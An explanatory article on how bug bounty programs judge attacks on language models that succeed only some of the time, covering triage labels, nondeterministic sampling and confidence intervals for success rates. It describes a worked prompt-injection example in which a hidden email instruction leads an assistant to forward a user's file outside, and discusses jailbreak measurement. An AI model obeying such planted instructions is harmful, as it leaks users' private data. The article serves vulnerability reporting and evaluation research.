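# When an attack on a language model that works only some of the time counts as a reportable vulnerability

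## How vulnerability reports are judged, and what changes with language models

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading another person's files. Independent researchers find many of these flaws and report them to the vendor, the company that makes the product. Some vendors run bug bounty programs, which pay for valid reports. Google and some other large vendors run their own programs, while many others use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports and often supplies the staff who check them.

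Much of the checking consists of following the researcher's steps and looking for the same result. This is harder with language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, because they can answer the same request differently each time. An attack may succeed in half of the tries, or in one of a hundred, or only with certain settings or a certain version of the model. A flaw may therefore be real even if someone follows the steps exactly and the attack fails.

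In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* (2026), HackerOne's CEO, Kara Sprague, says that the number of programs with AI products in scope doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%. She does not say how many of those reports described attacks that worked only some of the time.

### From submission to closure

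*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the bug bounty process into four stages: a researcher finds and submits a flaw, reviewers decide whether it is legitimate, the vendor fixes it, and the program pays the researcher. Most reports follow a set pattern. HackerOne (2025) advises researchers to name the affected product, summarise the flaw, list the steps to reproduce it and explain what an attacker would gain.

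The first assessment of a report is called triage. The triager has to work out whether the flaw is real, in scope, new and serious, often with little knowledge of the product. In *The View from the Other Side*, an account of her job as a HackerOne analyst, Pohekar writes that a triager may be opening an application for the first time just to test one report, and that setting up the right phone or operating system can take longer than the attack itself. In early 2025 HackerOne had a little over 45 analysts for more than 4,000 reports a week, or roughly 90 each. Analysts can dismiss duplicates and junk in minutes, but that workload still leaves little time to run one attack dozens of times.

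A triager who cannot make the attack work usually asks for more details. On HackerOne, the report is then marked Needs More Info, and the platform closes it automatically if it stays that way for more than 30 days, according to HackerOne's *Report States*. If the attack works, the triager passes the report to the vendor, whose own staff may test it again. The software company GitLab tells its engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's check in *HackerOne Process*, a page of its public handbook. The engineers then calculate a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public 0-to-10 scheme, and copy the report into the company's list of work to do. Pohekar writes that triagers base severity on the damage a report demonstrates, and that a researcher who claims greater damage has to prove it.

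Every report is eventually closed with a stated reason. HackerOne and Bugcrowd define the common reasons as follows. The HackerOne column comes from *Report States*, and the Bugcrowd column comes from Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* and *Assigning Submission Statuses*.

| Closure reason | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the flaw, and it is no longer reproducible | The vendor has fixed a valid flaw |
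| Informative (Bugcrowd: Informational) | The information is valid but requires no action | The vendor accepts the risk or will not fix the flaw |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the issue earlier, or the vendor already knew of it | The report takes on the state of the earlier one |
| Not Applicable | The report contains no valid reproducible issue and demonstrates no security consequence | The report does not apply to the product |
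| Not Reproducible | No separate state | The triager cannot reproduce the flaw from the information given |
| Out of Scope | No separate state; vendors often use Informative | The report falls outside the program's written criteria |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive or incomprehensible | No separate state |

The labels matter to researchers because HackerOne attaches reputation points to them. A resolved report adds 7 points, an informative one changes nothing, one marked Not Applicable subtracts 5, and one marked Spam subtracts 10. Researchers with high scores get priority for invitations to private programs, and may also get more benefit of the doubt. Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs that described much the same flaw but had different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got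 the better outcome in about 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in about 25%. Experienced researchers may write more convincing reports, so the figures do not prove favouritism.

The definitions do not fully settle how to classify a flaw that the triager could not reproduce. HackerOne's wording for Not Applicable seems to fit, and that label loses the reporter 5 points, yet a report is closed as Informative, with no loss of points, if a request for details goes unanswered. Zheng and colleagues, who sorted the reasons for rejection in one class of reports, also place unreproducible problems under Informative. Bugcrowd has a label for unreproducible flaws but explains it in two ways. On its page for researchers, it attributes the problem to the information in the report. On its page for vendors, it describes the flaw as "not reproducible at this time", which allows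 that a later test might go differently.

### Why vendors ask for reproduction

Reproduction separates real findings from mistakes, and vendors now receive a great many mistaken reports. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the open-source data transfer tool curl, says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of the reports to his project used to describe confirmed vulnerabilities. From 2025 the share fell below 5%, and each report took longer to confirm or refute. He ended the project's bounty in January 2026. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports to its open-source program in early October 2026 and, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*, blamed a surge of automated reports, the overwhelming majority of them invalid. Language models write fluent accounts of flaws that do not exist, so a well-written report is no longer much evidence that a flaw is real. In *Write triager-grade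 Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code*, a guide on the site of the bounty platform YesWeHack, pwnii (2026) writes that "a triager wants findings they can reproduce."

Engineers need to reproduce a flaw for a different reason, to find its cause. If they can trigger it at will, they can watch what the system does at each step and change one thing at a time. Otherwise, they have only the researcher's description to work from and may repair the wrong part.

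A fix needs testing too, and the obvious test is to run the attack again. HackerOne has a state called Retesting, in which the researcher checks the fix. HackerOne treats the result as a yes or a no. A triaged report describes a "live and reproducible vulnerability", and a resolved one describes something "no longer reproducible". An attack that used to work three times in ten and now works once in a hundred fits neither description well. One of Bugcrowd's rules raises a similar problem. If someone can still reproduce a flaw after its report is marked Resolved, Bugcrowd treats this as proof of a way around the fix and lets the researcher submit it as a new report, eligible for another reward. But when an attack works intermittently, the later success might be the old flaw, still working at a lower rate.

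### An attack that works three times in ten

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's email and can open the user's files. A researcher sends a test account an email with an instruction buried in its text to forward a certain file to an outside address. The researcher then asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. In 3 of 10 tries, the assistant forwards the file. In the other 7, it only writes the summary.

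The email attack is a prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The text is often hidden in a web page, email or file. In this case, the victim only asked for a summary. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce output that its rules forbid, usually in a session that nobody else sees.

Each try in the example is an attempt, one complete run of the attack from a fresh start, which ends in success or failure. The fresh start matters because earlier answers in the same conversation can influence the next one. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Here it is 30%, though ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The rate also depends on the grader, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the assistant had prepared the message in two of the seven failures and then stopped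 to ask for permission, a lenient grader would count five successes and a strict one three.

The 30% also applies only to one configuration, meaning everything apart from chance that shapes the output. This includes the model's version and its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token (a word or piece of a word). It also includes the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, its tools, the filters around it and the user's account.

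A triager who makes one attempt in exactly the same configuration has a 70% chance of not seeing the leak. If an engineer at the vendor also makes one attempt, the chance that both see it is 9%. But the triager's test account may lack the tool for opening files, or the vendor may have installed a new filter overnight. In that case the success rate may be zero, and further attempts wouldn't help. A failed attempt produces an ordinary summary of an inbox in both situations, so the triager can't tell them apart.

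A triager could close this report as Not Reproducible on Bugcrowd, or as Informative or Not Applicable on HackerOne. On some platforms, a triager might reject it even after seeing the attack leak the file. The *Reports Handbook* from Trustline, a smaller platform, lists an issue that is "not consistently reproducible" as an example of an informative report. Read literally, that includes an attack that leaks a private file three times in ten.

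### Google's first year of AI bug reports

In October 2023, Google extended its bounty program to generative AI products and published a table of what it would and would not reward (Google, 2023). The program covered prompt injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account, but not jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. Two other kinds of attack, hidden triggers in a model and inputs that fool a security control, qualified only if an attacker could "reliably" trigger the behaviour. Google did not say how often an attack had to work to count as reliable, and the table's entries on prompt injection did not mention reliability.

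A year later, researchers had sent Google over 140 reports on generative AI products, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024* dates to December 2024. About one in six had led a product team to put a mitigation in place, and Google had paid out more than $50,000. By March 2025, Google (2025) counted over 150 reports and over $55,000 in payments, with the same share of reports leading to improvements.

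Google noted that the one-in-six rate was close to the rate across its bounty program as a whole, so the figure doesn't suggest that AI reports fare worse than others. Google did not break down the other five-sixths, so it is unclear how many reports failed because staff could not reproduce them. Some were probably jailbreaks, since many researchers were working on problems that the program excluded. Google had excluded jailbreaks because they mostly affect the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and any given model may have an infinite number of them.

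According to the retrospective, staff sometimes could not reproduce what a researcher had seen, even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Configuration was part of the problem. Models in the same family can respond differently in ways that are hard to spot, and further training can make a problem disappear and later come back. A recording is more useful for ordinary software. Pohekar advises researchers to keep one in case a vendor fixes a flaw before triage, because HackerOne's analysts can then ask the vendor what it changed. With a language model, a recording shows that the attack succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts failed first, and it may not show which version of the model was running.

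Chance also made reports hard to reproduce. Google wrote that the same input may not reliably produce the same response, even when the request, model, tuning and configuration are identical. Staff who failed to reproduce a report could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the event happens only "about once every hundred times". A mistake in the setup is a reason to ask the researcher for details, an erroneous report should be closed, and a rare event needs more attempts. A few failures are not enough to tell these cases apart, because if an attack works 1% of the time, a triager who tries it ten times will see nothing about nine times in ten.

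Google said that it would look for ways to collect the technical details needed for reproduction without invading users' privacy. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate bounty program for AI and asked people to report objectionable content through the feedback function inside each product, because it records the user's context and the model version. That helps staff recover the configuration, but it doesn't tell them how many attempts to make. Rewards had also grown by then. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, one invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, several times what the AI program had paid in its whole first year.

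Any vendor that accepts reports on language models has to decide on a reproducibility threshold, the minimum success rate at which it accepts a report as valid. OpenAI's written threshold is 50%. Where the rules give no figure, triagers in effect apply one each time they decide to stop trying to reproduce an attack. The vendor also has to decide whether the attack must reach the threshold in the researcher's configuration on the day of the discovery, or in the triager's some weeks later, with another account and perhaps another version of the model. Too few attempts, or attempts in the wrong configuration, can produce a false closure, in which the vendor closes a report as not reproducible although the attack meets the threshold. Researchers contest "could not reproduce" closures, as in a dispute over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, and these disputes are hard to settle when neither side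 has recorded how many attempts it made or in what configuration.

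## Why identical requests can get different answers

A model's answers vary even when the configuration stays the same, mostly because the software picks tokens one at a time and partly at random. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but some variation usually remains because of the way servers do arithmetic.

### From scores to a chosen token

Before each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, give the version that includes temperature:

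pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a jailbreak leaves only two plausible first tokens. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other begins a compliant answer and has a score of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the chance of a refusal is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%, and it rises as the temperature is lowered.

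| Temperature | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At temperature 0.1, the model complies about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so most software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. A triager who chose temperature 0 to get a stable result would not see this attack work, although it succeeds in more than a quarter of attempts at temperature 1.

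Lowering the temperature pushes the attack's success rate towards 0 or 100%, depending on which token has the higher score. If the two scores were swapped, the attack would succeed 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and nearly always at 0.1.

Another common setting, top-p, can stop an attack from ever working. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a cut-off, and discards the rest. With a cut-off of 0.7, the refusal token in the example reaches the cut-off by itself, so the software discards all the others and the chance of compliance falls from 27% to zero.

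### How one early token shapes the answer

After each draw, the software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. If the answer opens with "Sure", instructions become a likely continuation, whereas "Sorry" makes an explanation of the refusal more likely. Two attempts that differ in one early draw can therefore end differently, one with a page of forbidden instructions and the other with a two-line apology.

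Later tokens can still change the outcome. Suppose the model complies in 90% of the answers that open with "Sure" and 2% of those that open with "Sorry". If "Sure" has a 27% chance and "Sorry" has the other 73%, the overall success rate is 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.02, or about 26%. Nearly all of those successes depend on the model drawing "Sure" first. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the decisive token may come in text the user never sees.

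### Why temperature 0 still varies

The same request often produces different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

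The order of the additions can change because servers save time by processing several users' requests together, in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so the same request can get slightly different scores when it runs alongside different requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect when a request is run alone and then in a batch.

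These differences usually affect only the last digits of a token's score and leave the ranking of the tokens unchanged. But when the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text can diverge from there, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. At temperature 0, an attack should therefore fail consistently when refusal has a clear lead, but may work intermittently when refusal and compliance are nearly tied.

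*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that answers vary mainly because the batch size changes with how busy the server is. Users can't see the batch size, so the answers seem to vary for no reason. The paper disputes the common explanation that the many processors inside a graphics chip may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Even on a graphics chip, repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

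To measure the variation, the company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, just after Feynman's birth date, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later differences produced the other versions.

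If a split like that one separated a refusal from a compliant answer, the attack would work 8 times in 1,000 at temperature 0. That is close to the one-in-a-hundred event that Google's staff could not distinguish from a mistaken report. The proportion would probably differ on a server with different traffic, so 8 in 1,000 isn't a general rate for temperature 0.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The company measured the slowdown in a separate test, in which a smaller model wrote 1,000 short passages on one graphics chip. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company said it had not put much effort into making the fix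 fast.

Operators can already use this remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on it in the same month. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead reduce the rounding error by storing a model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Higher precision makes different answers less likely, but Yuan et al. note that it can't guarantee identical ones.

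A vendor could set up a deterministic copy of its product for triagers. The copy would help engineers trace a fault, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a report is valid. At temperature 0, an attack that works 8 times in 1,000 on the live service would work every time on the copy or never, and most likely never.

### What a fixed seed guarantees

Above temperature 0, the random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the two-token example at temperature 1, the software could draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose the refusal if the number is below 0.731. With a seed that produces 0.9 at that point, the model would comply every time, as long as the scores stay the same.

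Rounding can shift the scores here too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the numerical variation as a change in the probabilities themselves, which may affect results at any temperature. A draw very close to 0.731 could then fall on either side of the cutoff.

Repeating a request through a commercial interface may not reproduce the answer, even with the same seed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes the seed as a beta feature and says the company makes a "best effort" to return identical results but does not guarantee them. The interface can also return a system fingerprint, which identifies the backend configuration and helps developers notice when OpenAI has changed it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" if the seed and all other parameters stay the same. Even when the fingerprint also matches, OpenAI warns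 of a small chance that the responses will differ.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says that some variation under matching seeds and fingerprints is "not uncommon". Its demonstration includes two stories about the origin of the universe, both generated with seed 42, in which a tiny point of light suddenly appears before the stories diverge. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's interface and found that differences were sparse and clustered at a small number of token positions. A difference at one of those positions could still matter a great deal if it determined whether the model refused or complied.

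Google Cloud also offers a seed on a best-effort basis and picks a random one by default. Anthropic's *Method*, a page in its Ruby library documentation, warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0. A triager may not be able to choose the temperature on some newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

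Seeds may also become harder to use at OpenAI. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer complains that Responses, the interface OpenAI recommends for new projects, has no seed setting. The developer also says OpenAI has deprecated the seed in the older interface, but OpenAI's reference page doesn't mention this.

These controls are mostly for developers. A researcher who attacks a finished product, such as an email assistant, usually can't set a seed or read a fingerprint. When a seed is available, it can help a triager reproduce the researcher's output, but it can't show how often the attack works. Ten runs with one seed will probably all succeed or all fail, whatever the success rate, so measuring that rate requires a new seed for each attempt.

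### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much chance affects refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipped if its responses didn't all get the same grade.

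| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All temperatures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column mixes chance with the effect of changing the temperature, so the columns for single temperatures are closer to a triager's situation. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But temperature 1 also had the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0% of responses, perhaps because the models wrote less coherently.

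Some of the flips come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests (17.6%), yet the grader gave mixed grades to 9 of them. Llama produced identical text for 643 requests (73.4%), and the grader gave mixed grades to 1 of them. For the remaining requests, the models' text varied between seeds.

The treatment of partial answers makes a larger difference. Averaged over all temperatures, 24.9% of requests flipped when responses were graded as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as successes for the attacker, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. In 20 responses, one request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its success rate is 40% if only full answers count and 85% if partial answers count too.

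The flip rates don't transfer directly to bug bounty reports, because Larsen used plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak or system prompt, and the models were far smaller than most commercial ones. Instability also varied by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same grade. By that measure, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

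Larsen also checked how well a single response represents a model's behaviour. For Llama at temperature 1, under a different grader, one response matched the majority grade of five in 90.3% of cases. The majority grade is the wrong standard for a vulnerability, though, because an attack that usually fails can still leak data. The email attack works three times in ten, so a triager who tries it only once will probably see the majority result, a failure, and miss the leak.

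### How differences grow over an agent's steps

An agent is a system in which a model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a loop. The software turns the model's text into an action, carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. A different token can therefore change the search, the documents it returns and every later step.

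One illustration uses a customer support agent handling a refund, with made-up scores for its possible actions. At temperature 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order first, 20.2% of passing the case to a human, 14.2% of asking a question and 1.9% of denying the request. The chance of a denial rises to 7.9% at temperature 2 and falls to 0.1% at 0.5. A rare choice is more likely to occur at least once in a longer task. If each of 30 steps carries a 2% chance of an unusual action, about 45% of runs will contain at least one.

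Attacks on agents often need several steps to succeed. Suppose the email assistant has to read the hidden instruction, act on it, find the file and send it, and each step succeeds 74% of the time. The whole attack then works about 30% of the time (0.74⁴). If the chance at each step fell to 60%, the attack would work only 13% of the time. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which they often aren't, since an agent may retry after an error, or one early refusal may make later ones more likely.

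Fixing the random seed doesn't keep a web page unchanged or stop a service from timing out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the context that the model received and the output of each tool, so that engineers can replay a run under the same conditions. This log would also help a triager interpret a failed attempt. If the assistant acted on the hidden instruction but the file search timed out, the attack came closer to working than a triager could tell from the harmless summary on the screen.

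## Measuring a success rate and reporting it as evidence

The email attack leaked the file in 3 of 10 attempts, so its estimated success rate is 30%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if someone repeated the attack forever in the same configuration. After ten attempts, the estimate may be far from the true rate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the success rate depends on the model, the scoring rule, how the tester tries to elicit the output, the threat model (who the attacker is and what they can do) and how the tester draws the sample. Two careful researchers can therefore report different rates for the same model and both be right.

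### What "reliable" can mean

In 2023, Google asked for attacks that "reliably" trigger a behaviour but didn't say what should stay the same from one attempt to the next. A researcher can repeat one input word for word, try the attack on different harmful requests, or try it on different targets, such as other accounts.

Suppose a researcher puts the same jailbreak text before ten forbidden requests, tries each request ten times and counts 50 successes in 100 attempts. The jailbreak may work about half the time on every request, or it may work every time on five requests and never on the other five. In the second case, a triager who tests only one request will see the attack either always succeed or always fail. A program that pays for universal jailbreaks, which should work on almost any forbidden request, therefore needs the count for each request as well as the total.

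An average success rate can also stay the same while the rates for individual requests change. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on Meta's Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests worked less often, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

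Repeating each request can't make up for testing only a few requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the possible questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score (a measure of how much it would differ from one test to another) by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A researcher who claims that a jailbreak works on most harmful requests therefore has to test many different requests.

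A prompt injection often has a single goal, such as stealing a particular file, so the variation that matters is between targets. Suppose the email attack works every time on 30% of accounts and never on the rest. Its success rate across accounts is 30%, but a researcher who repeats it on one account will measure either 100% or zero. An attacker who can email thousands of people would do equally well if the attack worked 30% of the time on every account, but a triager with one test account would then see it succeed in about 30% of attempts, rather than always or never.

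### How precise the estimate is

Researchers usually express the uncertainty from chance as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The usual textbook formula, with p as the estimated rate, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the normal-approximation formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 58%. The formula is unreliable for small samples and fails completely when every attempt has the same outcome. After ten failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the attack can never work.

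Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with between 3 and 100 results each. They knew the true rate behind every set, so they could check how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The Wilson interval has a centre and a margin on each side:

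centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

margin = z / (1 + z² / n) × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the centre is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384, or about 0.356. The margin is 1.416 × √(0.021 + 0.0096), or about 0.248. The interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If the researcher starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the Bayesian interval is nearly the same, at 11% to 61%.

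The Wilson method tests each possible success rate and includes in the interval only those at which the observed count would be unsurprising. Ten failures would be unsurprising for an attack that works a quarter of the time, so the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 10 attempts reaches 28%.

| Successes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
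| 6 of 20 | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% |
| 9 of 30 | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 39% | 22% to 40% |

If an attack succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the researcher can't tell whether it meets a threshold of 50%, such as OpenAI's. If it succeeds in 30 of 100, the confidence interval ends at 40%, so the attack very probably falls short. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a tianpan.co blog post on designing bug bounty programs, suggests that researchers measure the rate over at least 20 attempts. That is better than a triager's quick pass-or-fail test, but with 6 successes in 20, 50% is still just inside the interval.

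A researcher needs more attempts when the success rate is closer to the threshold. If the observed rate is 30%, about 25 attempts are enough to rule out a true rate of 50%. At 40% it takes nearly 100, and at 45% nearly 400. If an attack works about half the time, the researcher may never be able to show whether its true rate is above or below 50%.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier count, because doing so changes the rate the test is supposed to measure.

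Two measurements of the same attack's success rate will rarely match exactly. If a researcher reports 30 successes in 100 attempts and the vendor gets 20 in 100, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 22. Chance alone could explain this gap, so the vendor's result doesn't contradict the researcher's. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

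All these intervals account only for chance. They are misleading if the researcher left out some attempts, the grader made mistakes, or the attempts influenced one another.

### Choosing which runs to count

Suppose an attack works 30% of the time, and a researcher tries it 100 times in ten batches of ten. There is about an 80% chance that at least one batch contains five or more successes. If the researcher reported only that batch and left out the other 90 attempts, the report would wrongly suggest that the attack works at least half the time, even though every transcript in it was genuine.

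Stopping when the results look good also inflates the rate. If an attack works on 30% of attempts, a researcher who stops at the first success will stop after one attempt three times in ten, and can then truthfully report that the attack worked in 1 of 1.

Researchers can easily make a similar mistake by accident. They usually try many wordings of an attack and keep the one that works best. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true success rate of 30%, and the researcher tries each ten times. There is about a 62% chance that the best one succeeds at least six times. The researcher may then submit it as an attack that works 60% of the time, although it is no better than the other 19. When the triager makes fresh attempts, the rate will probably fall towards 30%, and the researcher may suspect that the vendor has quietly fixed the flaw.

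To avoid this, the researcher should settle on the wording and the number of attempts, then start a new count. The earlier runs don't belong in that count, but they are still useful to the vendor because they show how hard the attack was to find.

Published research has similar problems. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. More patients will probably be alive after two years than after three, so the comparison is weak evidence of which treatment is better, however many patients enrol.

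In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 by varying the settings that control how it picks tokens. They reported success on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an established attack called GCG. But their method generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for grading, while GCG got one response per request. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is about 98%, so the two figures give little idea of which attack is better.

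Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition. They gave 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model without a jailbreak, at a very high temperature, and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, with most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who reports that a jailbreak worked at least once in 50 attempts should also report how often the request alone works at least once in 50 attempts.

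The names of these measures don't help much, because papers use "Top-1" for different things. Suppose one jailbreak text works only on requests 1 to 5 and another only on requests 6 to 10. A paper that counts a request as a success if either text works would report 100%, while a paper that applies the single best text to all ten requests would report 50%. The rate can also depend on whether researchers test the attack on the requests they used to develop it or on new ones, because an attack tuned to ten requests may do much worse on others.

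### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. If r is the true success rate, c is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the measured rate will on average be:

c × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each of which an attack defeats exactly half the time. A grader that judges 80% of the outputs from each system correctly measures a success rate of 46% on one and 60% on the other. To get 60%, it would have to catch 90% of the real successes and count 30% of the failures as successes (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6). On the other system, it would catch 76% of the successes and miscount 16% of the failures. A grader's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its count is too high or too low.

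Failures miscounted as successes matter most when the attack rarely works, because there are more failures to miscount. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the grader recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate will be nearly 6%, and about 85% of the recorded successes will be mistakes.

Changing the grader can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who graded the same attack in two ways. With a rule-based grader, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

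Sometimes the grader correctly decides that the model complied, but the request was harmless. One of the 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues, which were all meant to break vendors' usage policies, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's policy and judged that complying would clearly break it in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be allowed in two. Many of the requests asked only whether the model could do something. A researcher who reports a jailbreak should therefore name the rule that the output breaks.

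These errors also weaken the evidence from a single success. Kaur treats a reproduced harmful output as evidence that the model can produce it, and puts the strength of that evidence at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report such an output by mistake. The finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100 if ε is 1 in 100, but by only 4 if ε is 1 in 4.

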